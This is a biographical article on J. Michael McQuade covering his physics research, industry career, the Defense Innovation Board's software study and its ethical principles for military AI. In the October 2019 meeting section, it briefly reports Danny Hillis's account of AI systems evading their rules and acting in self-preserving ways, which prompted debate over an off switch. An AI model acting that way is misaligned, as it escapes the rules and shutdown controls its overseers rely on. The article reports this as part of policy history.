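# J. Michael McQuade: from industrial research executive to defense technology adviser

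## Physics, industrial research and advice to the Obama administration, 1983 to 2018

J. Michael McQuade is an American physicist who ran research groups and businesses for large manufacturers before turning to technology policy. By 2016 he had spent more than thirty years at manufacturers, the last ten at a defense contractor. He was a founding member of the Defense Innovation Board, which began advising the US Secretary of Defense on technology that year. He co-chaired the board's study of how the Pentagon buys and maintains software and led its work on ethical principles for military AI. In 2024 he became the first director of a program at Harvard's Belfer Center that, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *J. Michael McQuade*, works on policy problems involving both technology and geopolitics.

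### Charm quarks at Fermilab

McQuade earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in physics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to Gerson (2019) in *McQuade Brings Capital Perspectives to CMU*, he received his doctorate in 1983 and spent three years of his graduate study at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab), outside Chicago, researching charm quark production.

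Quarks are the constituents of protons, neutrons and related heavier particles. Ordinary matter is built from only two kinds, up and down. Charm is a heavier kind that James Bjorken and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1964, and the first strong evidence for it came in the autumn of 1974. Making a charm quark takes a high-energy collision, and the particle containing it decays within about a trillionth of a second. Physicists therefore have to show that some of the particles left behind came from charm, then estimate how often collisions of a given type produce it.

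McQuade almost certainly worked on Fermilab's experiment E515. Ginther (1985), in *A Search for Charmed Mesons Produced in Hadronic Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, thanked Mike McQuade as one of six colleagues whose efforts mattered most to the experiment, and cited McQuade's own 1983 thesis. Physicists from Carnegie Mellon, Fermilab, Northwestern and Notre Dame ran E515. The proposal dates from 1976, after other groups had seen charmed particles in collisions between electrons and positrons. The E515 group wanted to find them in collisions between hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. Charm is much rarer in those collisions. The group collected the data in the spring of 1981 by firing a beam of pions, which are light hadrons, at a beryllium target.

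Only about 0.2 percent of those collisions produced charm, by Ginther's later estimate, so the main difficulty was deciding what to record. Charm quarks appear together with their antiparticles, so the group built a detector with two arms. Thick, dense material in the first arm stopped nearly everything except muons, which are similar to electrons but heavier and are often emitted when charmed particles decay. A muon energetic enough to get through triggered the recording of the event. The second arm was an open magnetic spectrometer for detecting what the partner particle decayed into. Its magnet bent the paths of charged particles, and the physicists could use the bend to work out each particle's charge and momentum.

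The rest was arithmetic on a large scale. If a parent particle splits into two pieces with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, then the quantity

m = √[(E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²]

equals the parent's mass, in units where the speed of light is 1. The physicists computed m for the candidate pairs of tracks in each event and plotted the results. Unrelated pairs scatter across the whole plot. Pairs from a real parent pile up at one value, which for the neutral D meson, a light charmed particle, is about 1.865 GeV. The group had a check on false bumps, too. In the most common decays of charm, a charged kaon in the second arm should have the same charge as the muon in the first. So they plotted the pairs with matching charges separately from the pairs with opposite charges, and a bump from real charm ought to show up only among the matching ones.

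The group recorded 2,302,453 events, of which 290,708 survived Ginther's analysis. He estimated that charm accounted for about 20 percent of the survivors, an enrichment of roughly a hundredfold, but the signal was still faint. Ginther, Edelstein and colleagues (1987) published the first of these mass plots in *Physical Review D*, in *Search for charmed mesons produced in hadronic interactions*. McQuade was one of the 32 authors. They saw no significant bump for the D meson. In a search for the D\*, a slightly heavier relative, they found an excess of 30 ± 16 combinations, which is less than two standard errors from zero.

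Later analyses of the experiment did somewhat better. *Inclusive charged-D production in 205-GeV/c pi- Be interactions* (1989) reports a signal of 31 ± 11 charged D\* particles. In *Inclusive neutral-D production in 205-GeV/c pi -Be interactions* (1992), which has the same 32 authors as the 1987 paper, Sarmiento, Mooney and colleagues returned to the neutral D meson and found 153 ± 46 combinations above background, more than three standard errors. From this they calculated a cross section of about 41 microbarns for each proton or neutron in the target, a figure that depends on their assumed model of charm production. The cross section is the effective target area that expresses how likely a collision is to produce charm. Ginther had already called the data "not decisive" in his thesis and expected the field to move to detectors that could pick out the point where a charmed particle decays.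 By 1992 McQuade had been in industry for ten years.

### Medical imaging at 3M, Imation and Kodak

McQuade worked for 3M twice, before and after Eastman Kodak, though short biographies tend to list 3M, Imation and Kodak in a row, as if he had worked for each only once. *Kodak loses Health Imaging leader* (2002), a Rochester Business Journal report from the week he left Kodak, gives the clearest account of the order. It dates his arrival at 3M, the Minnesota manufacturer, to 1982. Gerson puts the move after the doctorate, which would make it 1983 at the earliest, but McQuade told the Rochester paper that he had spent 14 years at 3M, and counting back from the Imation spin-off in 1996 gives 1982. He probably started work before the university conferred the degree.

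At 3M, McQuade first worked on research and development of high-end systems for capturing, processing and displaying images. The customers were in health care, industrial imaging and remote sensing (the observation of the earth from aircraft or satellites), according to UConn School of Engineering's *J. Michael McQuade*. The work was fairly similar to the three years he had spent extracting faint signals from a particle detector.

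McQuade moved to Imation when 3M spun it off in 1996, then to Kodak when Kodak bought Imation's medical imaging business in late 1998. A Clinica notice from the time, *Eastman Kodak (US) sets up senior management team for health imaging division*, lists him as general manager of worldwide operations, coming from Imation. In October 2000 Kodak made him president of its Health Imaging business.

Kodak was then trying to move from film to digital products, and so was its Health Imaging business. Hospitals still bought X-ray film but had begun to replace it. In January 2001 McQuade reorganized the business. Under the plan described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Kodak Health Imaging reorganizes to emphasize digital, e-health* (2001), a new unit called Digital Solutions took over digital X-ray equipment, medical printing, software for storing and transmitting scans, and software for managing a radiology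 department's records. McQuade ran the unit on an interim basis, so his job included selling software fifteen years before the Pentagon asked him about it.

More than half of the division's business already came from digital sources, and four in five of the more than 45 products it had launched in 2000 were digital. McQuade did not propose to drop film. "We still have a core strength in analog," he told Diagnostic Imaging, and he argued that Kodak had to keep that base to be ready when its customers moved to digital. He thought Kodak's own awkward transition gave it "a lot of sympathy for what our customers are going through." The division expected sales to grow by 6 to 9 percent in 2001.

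It is hard to say how well this went. McQuade was president of the business for about fifteen months. When he left, the Rochester Business Journal called it "beleaguered" and said he had been leading the effort to revive it. Kodak's president, Patricia Russo, said a profit-improvement plan was on pace and would bring benefits later in the year. That may have been true, but companies often make such reassurances when an executive resigns. Kodak as a whole had announced layoffs the previous autumn.

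3M rehired McQuade in January 2002 to head a new Medical Division, formed by combining its skin health and medical-surgical units. *McQuade leaves Kodak* (2002), a report from AuntMinnie, a radiology news site that Kodak had acquired, gives the same sequence as the Rochester paper: 14 years at 3M, two at Imation's medical imaging business, then Kodak. McQuade explained that he was returning "to a company I know well." *J. Michael McQuade*, a biography that the manufacturer Albany International published after he joined its board of directors, dates his later posts: Kodak Health Imaging from 2000 to 2001, 3M's medical business from 2002 to 2006, and United Technologies from 2006 to 2018.

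### United Technologies

United Technologies (UTC), the predecessor of RTX, was much larger and more varied than the businesses McQuade had run. Its annual filing for 2006 covers Otis elevators, Carrier air conditioning, a fire and security business, Pratt & Whitney jet engines, Hamilton Sundstrand aerospace systems and Sikorsky helicopters. Some of its work was for the military; Pratt & Whitney, for instance, had sold the F100 fighter engine to the US Air Force. McQuade spent twelve years at this military supplier and later advised the Pentagon on acquisition, the rules and steps by which it specifies, funds, buys, tests and maintains what it uses.

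He was senior vice president for science and technology. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Michael McQuade Named Vice President for Research* (2018), he provided "strategic oversight and guidance" for research, engineering and development across the company's business units and at its central laboratory, the United Technologies Research Center.

United Technologies spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 2006, the year McQuade arrived. Its *Form 10-Q* (2017) reports spending of $582 million in the third quarter of 2017, a little under 4 percent of sales and equivalent to about $2.3 billion a year. McQuade's role was to oversee and guide research rather than control this budget, and each business unit had its own president. The 2006 filing lists those presidents as executive officers, along with the heads of finance, law and human resources, but does not include McQuade.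 His absence is only weak evidence of his standing, since the list is a legal category and he was new. Still, he seems to have been a senior adviser inside the company who could steer the units' research without directly running most of it.

McQuade's job included work on the company's partnership with the University of Connecticut, and he sat on the advisory board of the university's School of Engineering. A biography the school published while he was still at the company calls him "instrumental" in strengthening research ties between the two. The school also credits him with helping the university toward a more sustainable energy footprint. Its praise should be discounted somewhat because it was thanking a benefactor. McQuade was also a director of the Connecticut Science Center and of Project HOPE, a health charity.

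### What an advisory committee can do

While at United Technologies, McQuade began to serve on federal advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts that give the US government nonbinding advice. Members usually keep their regular jobs.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires each committee to have a charter that states its purpose. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. The membership must be fairly balanced in its points of view. A federal employee calls or approves the meetings, attends them and can adjourn them. The public can normally attend, with advance notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, though an agency may close a meeting for reasons such as discussing classified material.

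Within those limits, a committee can question officials, gather evidence and publish recommendations, including ones the agency dislikes. It cannot spend the agency's money, sign contracts, write regulations or give orders. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the Act requires the president to tell Congress within a year how the administration proposes to act on it, or why it proposes not to act. The Act puts no such duty on a cabinet secretary, so even a good report can be ignored if the secretary has lost interest or leaves office the following month.

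### The Energy board and PCAST

McQuade's first such panel was the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, which advises the head of the US Department of Energy. The department maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and funds a network of national laboratories, including Fermilab, where McQuade had trained. His second panel was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the White House on science and technology across the government.

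Carnegie Mellon University dates McQuade's service on the Energy board to 2009 through 2017 and on PCAST to 2013 through 2017. Its *Retirement of Dr. J. Michael McQuade* (2021) gives the same years, but two notices from one employer count as one piece of evidence. The Energy dates may be rounded, since the Obama administration also began in 2009 and ended in 2017. The order of the appointments looks right, because the Connecticut biography from his years at United Technologies lists the Energy board but not PCAST, which fits a text written before 2013.

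Panels like these publish their reports under the name of the whole committee. A member may have drafted a chapter, opposed it unsuccessfully, or first read it shortly before the vote. McQuade therefore shares responsibility for PCAST's advice to President Obama in those years, but his membership is poor evidence of what he personally thought about any one recommendation.

Carnegie Mellon made McQuade a trustee in about 2012, and he joined the Defense Innovation Board when it started in 2016. By Carnegie Mellon's dates, he was then advising the White House, the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of Defense at the same time, while still a senior executive at United Technologies, which sold jet engines to the military. He retired from United Technologies in 2018, and Carnegie Mellon named him its vice president for research that August.

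## The Defense Innovation Board and its study of military software, 2016 to 2019

Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Board in March 2016 and named McQuade to it on July 26. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the board. Other members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Aaron Mehta of Defense News considered McQuade a less flashy name than some but a notable choice, because United Technologies was the only legacy defense contractor involved.

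Carter wanted the board to support people who would "try new things, fail fast, and iterate." That is much easier at an internet company than at a jet engine maker, where a software fault can kill people. McQuade had spent ten years overseeing research at a jet engine maker. He could also tell the other members how the Pentagon's rules looked to a supplier.

### The conflict of interest

The same job gave McQuade a stake in the board's advice. Changes to Pentagon purchasing could help or hurt his employer, and a board member might hear of plans before competitors did.

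The board operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Outside experts on Pentagon boards normally serve as "special government employees," a part-time status that brings them under the federal conflict-of-interest statute. The statute makes it a crime for them to take part in a particular government matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. But a regulation exempts advisory committee members whose conflict comes from their outside job, if the matter applies generally and affects their employer no differently from similar companies. A United Technologies executive therefore could not advise on a Pratt & Whitney engine contract, but could advise on purchasing rules for every contractor.

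The board's software study was a permitted kind of advice. There is little sign that McQuade skewed it in favor of United Technologies, which he left in 2018 while the study was under way. In the final report, the board recommended that contractors hand over source code and predicted opposition from companies already selling software to the military.

His next job, at Carnegie Mellon, raised a similar question. The university runs the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center whose staff helped with the study. Two of the study's lesser recommendations called for more software research and for bringing tools from universities into military use, which would benefit universities in general, including Carnegie Mellon.

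### The SWAP study

Congress ordered the Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) study in section 872 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018. It told the board to review the Pentagon's software rules and programs and to recommend specific changes, including new laws. McQuade co-chaired the work with Richard Murray, a professor at the California Institute of Technology. They had one year from April 5, 2018, to complete it.

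The Pentagon then slowed the group's work. *Software Is Never Done* (2019), the final report by McQuade, Murray and colleagues, includes an aside about the delays, which Murray signed and marked as a rant. The group had picked four outside experts by February 2018. Only two ever joined, and neither took part until November 1, thirty weeks into a 52-week study. By then the group had visited five of its six programs and written seven of its eight concept papers. Permission to use Google's office software took another 17 weeks.

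The study's main conclusion was that the Pentagon buys software as if it were hardware. Officials spend years writing requirements, take bids, choose a contractor and wait for a product that meets every requirement. Later improvements come as large upgrades, each of which repeats the whole process. This works tolerably for an aircraft carrier, but users' needs and the enemy's tactics have often changed by the time software arrives.

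McQuade and colleagues set typical Pentagon performance against targets for four types of software. They called the targets notional.

| | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, customized | Custom, on ordinary computers | Custom, built into special hardware | Typical at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of program to first useful version | under 1 month | under 3 months | under 6 months | under 1 year | 3 to 5 years |
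| Discovery of a security hole to repair | under 1 week | under 1 week | under 1 week | under 1 week | 1 to 18 months |
| Finished code to code in use | under 1 week | under 1 hour | under 1 day | under 1 month | 1 to 18 months |

The report has three main themes. The first is that speed, including the time between releases, is the most important measure of a software program. The second is that software depends on talented people, whom the Pentagon struggles to hire and promote. The third is that software differs from hardware, and that not all software is alike.

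The emphasis on speed was the most contentious of these, since many officials believed that moving slowly kept systems secure. *Software Is Never Done* argued that attackers move quickly, so a military that takes a year to repair a known hole is less safe. Some objected that military software is special because lives depend on it. The study answered that lives also depend on software in aircraft and hospitals, both fields in which McQuade had worked.

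The ten main recommendations fall under four "lines of effort":

- Congress and the Pentagon should rewrite their rules for software. They should create (1) one or more new acquisition pathways and (2) a new budget category.
- The Pentagon's central offices and the military services should build shared digital infrastructure. This means (3) common platforms for developing and releasing software, (4) automated testing, and (5) mutual recognition of security approvals, so that a tool cleared for one program need not go through the whole process again for the next.
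- They should also create careers for technical staff, with (6) software units in each service and (7) training in modern methods for the officials who manage and buy software.
- The Pentagon and industry should change how they buy and build software. The government should (8) get access to the source code of software written for it, (9) treat security as a first-order concern inside the network as well as at its edge, and (10) replace rigid specifications with a few essential requirements and a ranked list of desired features.

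### A new pathway and a new kind of money

An acquisition pathway is the set of rules a program follows from the first request to use in the field. The study by McQuade and his colleagues included draft legislation for two pathways, one for applications on ordinary computers and one for software embedded in weapons. Programs would have to field software within about a year and release new versions at least yearly after that. Officials would start with a short list of problems and desired features and re-rank it with users as the work went on, instead of using the Pentagon's standard process for approving requirements.

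Contracting would also speed up. The Pentagon could award a contract within 90 days of asking for proposals, after talking to at least two of the best-qualified companies, "without regard to price." The first contract could run for a year and cost up to $50 million, with an option for a second year at up to $100 million. The draft put these numbers in brackets for Congress to change. Ignoring price when selecting a contractor was a bold proposal for spending public money. The safeguards were the short contract, constant contact with users and automated tests to show early whether the code worked, though $50 million was still a lot to risk on software that might fail.

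The proposed budget category would cover a software program for its whole life. Congress gives the Pentagon separate pots of money, known as "colors of money," for research and development, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance. It is fairly clear when a tank's development ends and its maintenance begins, but a programmer may repair a fault and add a feature on the same afternoon, and the two jobs may require different pots. The study also proposed replacing the usual budget forms with data drawn automatically from the development tools, such as release times and failure rates. The data would cover the past three years, with targets for the next two.

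In response to the concern that Congress might see "software is never done" as an invitation to fund programs forever, the report argued that some needs are permanent, such as processing data from overhead sensors, and that Congress could judge a steady yearly sum by its results. This seems right in principle, but it requires overseers to agree on what good results look like. The report complained that they did not, and that as many as 17 people besides the program manager could intervene in one program. It listed this excess of oversight among the problems its authors could not work out how to fix.

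### Kessel Run

The report's leading example of success was Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that worked from a rented office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its military programmers sat beside programmers from the company Pivotal and wrote software for the centers that plan air operations. One of their applications replaced a whiteboard that staff had used to plan in-flight refueling.

Dan Ward, who wrote up the case for the study, compared Kessel Run with its predecessor, AOC 10.2. The Air Force spent $430 million on AOC 10.2 over ten years "without delivering any meaningful capability," in Senator John McCain's words, and then cancelled it. Kessel Run took less than 130 days to install an approved platform for building and running software on a classified network at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. It then copied the platform to a base in South Carolina and set up another platform in South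 Korea.

The contrast is striking but somewhat unfair. The $430 million was for modernizing an entire system, while the 130 days covered one platform at one base, and Ward gave no cost for it. Ward was also openly enthusiastic, and the study noted that such contributed cases did not necessarily reflect its authors' views.

Murray's account of the failing Joint Space Operations Center Mission System, which tracks objects in orbit, is a more useful guide to what goes wrong. The program's second stage had a budget of just under $1 billion, and many of its requirements seemed to date from about 2000. Its management office had 200 to 260 staff, and its supposedly quick work cycles lasted six to nine months. Murray, who was visiting the program, estimated that a small team could do the job for $10 million to $20 million a year, but nobody had tested that estimate.

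### The Do's and Don'ts

The study group published its advice in short drafts as it worked. The draft most closely tied to McQuade is *Defense Innovation Board Do’s and Don’ts for Software*, a November 2018 working paper he wrote with Milo Medin, a Google executive on the board, and Murray. Because the three wrote it together, it is unclear from the paper which ideas were McQuade's own.

The paper pairs each bad habit with a better one and names the law or rule that stands in the way. It recommends requiring developers to meet users and then starting small, rather than spending two years on detailed requirements. It says the Pentagon should accept a 70 percent solution (also a notional figure) within months and add to it every few weeks, instead of defining success as meeting every requirement. It also advises against customizing payroll or travel software to fit military procedures when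 the Pentagon could buy a commercial product and change the procedures.

Operational testing is one example of the legal obstacles. Under the statute cited in *Software Is Never Done*, a major program cannot go beyond low-rate production until independent testers have completed an operational test and reported on it. This check makes sense for a missile before the factory increases output, but software has no factory, so the rule only delays finished code. *Software Is Never Done* recommended that Congress let independent testing run alongside deployment, with automated tests to keep pace with development.

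They acknowledged that a submarine at sea may have no network connection for receiving an update, that crews need training on new versions, and that a confusing change does more harm on a warship than in a consumer app. In their last "don't", they advised against turning documents like theirs into a process and enforcing compliance. They preferred that the Pentagon hire competent people and give them freedom to act.

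### An old diagnosis

The board acknowledged that little of this was new and listed reports on military software going back 37 years. A 1987 task force under the computer scientist Fred Brooks had already blamed management rather than technology, and a 2000 panel counted 134 earlier recommendations, very few of which the Pentagon had carried out. Even the separate pathway had a precedent in a 2009 proposal for a special acquisition system for information technology.

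McQuade and colleagues offered three reasons for the inertia. Senior leaders and young programmers wanted change, but the officials between them had built careers on following the existing rules, and nobody rewarded them for taking risks. Congress felt it had already given the Pentagon flexibility it had not used. And decades of rules written for hardware had shaped the purchasing system.

The authors gave three reasons why this study might fare better than earlier ones. They said that the real work lay in their conversations with officials before and after publication, which had created a group of advocates inside the Pentagon. They also pointed to their emphasis on speed, and to having written something "shorter and pithier" that people might read. The claim about length is weak, since their main report runs to 78 pages by their own count, compared with 41 for the 1987 report and 28 for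 a 2018 report by the Defense Science Board, another Pentagon panel.

The better reasons were practical. Congress had asked for this study, and it included draft laws and a plan that gave each recommendation an owner and a date. When the board unanimously approved the draft in the spring of 2019, McQuade announced that the Pentagon had funded the staff team to stay and help carry out the recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board introduces software acquisition study*. The article credits that team with creating the document.

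Within months, the board revisited its recommendation that the government receive source code. Access would let the government scan programs for weaknesses, repair them and avoid dependence on the original supplier, but contractors feared giving away what they sold. The report had tried to address both concerns by giving the government the code and the right to use, scan, rebuild and extend it, while letting contractors keep licensing protection for anything they had developed with their own money. This was evidently not clear enough, and on October 31, 2019, Murray presented a clarification, which the members present, including McQuade, approved without dissent. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record the vote but not the new wording.

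### What the Pentagon did with the advice

Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the pathway in Section 800 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The section kept the study's division between applications and embedded software. The Pentagon issued a standing instruction for the pathway in October 2020. It requires government and contractor teams to use modern iterative methods, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. One example is DevSecOps, which combines development, security and day-to-day operation in one continuous cycle.

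Congress created a smaller version of the budget category than the study had proposed. Starting in fiscal 2021, it let a small group of programs pay for development, purchase and upkeep from one budget line, but only as a pilot within the existing research account.

In *Software Acquisition* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's progress on 17 recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board. The Pentagon had at least partly carried out all 17, but 13 still had unfinished actions. GAO's examples of substantial progress were the streamlined acquisition process and the funding pilot, both from McQuade and Murray's study. Training had improved, but the Pentagon had not established a cadre of software developers. Officials said they had met the intent of the recommendations and would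 not complete every action, partly because some were impractical or outdated. That explanation is plausible for some items after four years, but it is harder to accept for the missing developer cadre, since the shortage of in-house talent was one of the study's three themes.

The Pentagon required the new methods on the software pathway but not for weapon programs outside it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Ensure Full Implementation of Agile Principles*. GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan for giving all programs modern engineering tools. In a separate review of testing policy, GAO found some good practices in the rules for the software pathway but very few in those for major weapons.

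In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon programs. His memo, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), also set two default contracting methods for the pathway: the commercial solutions opening, a broad call for companies to propose products, and the "other transaction," an agreement free of many standard procurement rules. Officials had 30 days to produce a plan.

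McQuade and Murray's group had hoped the pathway would become the preferred one, so Hegseth's order gave them much of what they wanted. Under their timetable, all the Pentagon's software projects would have switched voluntarily by fiscal 2022, but three years later Hegseth was still complaining that the Pentagon bought software through a process built for hardware. His memo does not mention the board, and other panels had pressed for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much credit the SWAP study deserves. The evidence of its influence is strongest for the 2019 law, which came months after the board's draft.

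Much of the work on people and management remained open in January 2026, when GAO last updated the status of its recommendations. The Pentagon had carried out two of the seven recommendations GAO made in 2023, both of which called for implementation plans. It was still reviewing options for staffing the reforms and had not fully settled its leaders' responsibilities. It had also declined to write a separate plan for its software workforce, saying that a 2023 plan for cyber staff covered those workers. The charter and strategy for a "software cadre" to assist with the changes were due by September 2026.

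In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* concluded that the Pentagon had struggled to fully enact its existing reforms to increase speed. GAO also found that weapon programs were making more use of modern software methods outside the software pathway, so some of the change in practice has come without the special rules the board designed.

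## Principles for military AI and what became of them, 2018 to 2026

In July 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for the military's use of AI. That spring thousands of Google employees had protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze surveillance footage. In a letter quoted by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, they rejected building technology for military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes." In June Google decided not to renew the contract.

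The protest was probably not the only reason for the request. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy promised guiding principles for lawful and ethical use, and that summer Congress told the department to develop ethical policies for AI. But the Pentagon also wanted the technology industry's help, and according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, the board's work was partly meant to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. Schmidt, the board's chairman, was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, and Medin, another member, was a Google vice president.

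### Fifteen months of consultation

Schmidt gave the project to the board's science and technology subcommittee. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons, joined as an outside expert and wrote the documents with the subcommittee's members. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) calls her the principles' primary author. McQuade presented the work and defended it to reporters, but it is unclear how much of the wording was his.

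According to the supporting volume of its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board planned three university visits, each combining a closed roundtable of experts with a public listening session. On the first visit, to Harvard in January 2019, the board held only the roundtable. A federal government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the *Federal Register*, so the board could not give the required notice of a public session. Carnegie Mellon, by then McQuade's employer, hosted both kinds of session in March. Stanford did the same in April, when so many experts wanted to attend that the board split the roundtable in two.

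The participants included a retired general, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Facebook's chief AI scientist and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, also took part; they later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Attendance did not imply endorsement. McQuade told the board's public meeting that the range of views included those of "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI," CSET reported.

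The board also tested its drafts inside the government. A working group from about 25 defense organizations met monthly, with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft principles and pointed out operational problems the wording might worsen. The board held a classified "red team" session, in which participants play the adversary, and a tabletop exercise that applied the principles to realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence about AI in war. The board started with 25 draft principles and ended with five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

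### What the five principles ask

The principles cover payroll and maintenance software as well as weapons. "Our focus is as much on non-combat as on combat systems," McQuade told reporters. The supporting volume explains what each would require in practice:

- Responsible: people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and for the outcomes. Those who design, buy and test a system should settle who answers for what before something goes wrong. A commander needs enough training and information to make an informed decision to use it. Engineers should also consider ways to slow a fast exchange with an enemy's machines, much as circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange, so that leaders have time to de-escalate.
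- Equitable: the Pentagon should avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. Engineers building a tool to help select officers for promotion should check whether past records are skewed, and the officers should have a way to dispute its ratings. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military wants its fights to be unfair. It also accepted deliberate bias, since a targeting system ought to favor hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians.
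- Traceable: technical experts should understand how a system works and be able to audit its data, design and methods. Engineers would record where the data came from, how they cleaned and labeled it, and which uses it suits. Program managers and commanders would need logs of who used the system and for what purpose.
- Reliable: each system should have a well-defined use, and the Pentagon should test its safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. This is hard when a system keeps learning in the field, because the tested version soon differs from the one in service. The board admitted that traditional testing was not good enough for such systems. It wanted stronger assurance where lives were at stake, and perhaps none where nothing was.
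- Governable: a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and there should be a way to shut it off if it misbehaves. Engineers should catalog the ways it could fail, isolate its parts and let operators interrupt it safely. Some systems should stop or ask a human for guidance when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

The main report of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* added twelve recommendations. The first, probably the most important, called for official policy documents to give the principles a "lasting nature." Another proposed a steering committee under the deputy secretary of defense to check that AI projects followed them. The board wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then coordinated the Pentagon's AI work, to sort uses by risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could move quickly and others would get more scrutiny. It also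 recommended better testing, along the lines of the SWAP study.

### The meeting of October 31, 2019

The Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University with seven voting members in the room and five on the phone. Before the AI Ethics Principles came up, McQuade and Jen Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, presented a recommendation called the Campaign for an AI Ready Force. According to the minutes, Pahlka said that such a force needed more than skilled people, and McQuade covered the parts that did not concern talent. The minutes give no details of what he said. The members approved the campaign unanimously.

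McQuade then introduced the principles, and the members had trouble agreeing on the "governable" one. The draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, without specifying who or what would do it. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had joined by phone, wanted a reliable off switch and, according to Medin, felt strongly that the word "human" should be in the text. He had built AI systems that found "very tricky ways around the rules" he gave them, and some of their behavior was "kind of self-preserving." Technical difficulties made the discussion harder, but the members eventually agreed on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and approved the principles unanimously by voice vote, according to Defense Daily and the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019).

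The principle included the word Hillis wanted, but the "or" beside it meant that an automatic cutoff alone would suffice. McQuade confirmed this to reporters afterward, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). He said the text was neutral about whether a human, a simple automated system or another AI controlled the switch, but required a way to detect "when a system is doing something that it's not intended to do." Medin suggested that ordinary software, or hardware that made certain actions impossible, could do the job.

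The board also did not require every AI system to have a complete shut-off, so the principle was less strict than the "off switch" in the headlines suggests. In a footnote, the board noted that the military might already use weapons it could not turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the military.

McQuade said that day that the principles were also meant to promote openness. "We need to provide clarity to the public," he said, about "how, when, why and where the department will use AI." He also said the board could only advise. "The adoption of any principles needs to be the responsibility of the secretary," C4ISRNET quoted him as saying. He hoped the list would last but would not call it "timeless," because both the technology and the ethical questions would keep changing.

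### What the Pentagon changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles, and the Pentagon announced them on February 24, 2020. The official text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the board's in several places. The changes to "governable" are easiest to see beside the draft that Hillis had objected to:

| | Draft before the meeting | Board's final text, October 2019 | Pentagon's text, February 2020 |
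|---|---|---|---|
| What a system must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How to stop it | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" |
| When to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

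The Pentagon largely returned to the earlier draft on the question the board had debated longest. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's advice. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he also argued that the "traceable" principle had become stronger. The board wanted "technical experts" to understand AI systems, while the Pentagon's version applies to all "relevant personnel."

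Shanahan was right about that edit, but others weakened the text. The board had made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the Pentagon dropped that word. It also promised to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid." Dropping "outcomes" matters most for McQuade's position, because he had told reporters that nobody could say "the machine screwed up, oh well." The adopted text is less clear than the board's, but it still makes personnel responsible for using AI, so a commander could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

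### Too weak or too slow?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and other activists wanted prohibitions, but the principles contain none. A weapon that selects and attacks people on its own could comply if humans exercised "appropriate" judgment and answered for the results. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not prohibit such weapons either, though it required senior approval for some. The Arms Control Association, which favors limits on weapons, noted in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* that only the "governable" principle dealt with unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems. It still thought that all five principles, if fully implemented, could do much to reduce the risks.

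The board defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human control suits every system. It quoted an earlier US statement that the right level depends on factors including what the weapon does, how near civilians are and how quickly conditions change. This is reasonable, but it lets the people the principle is supposed to restrain decide what level is appropriate.

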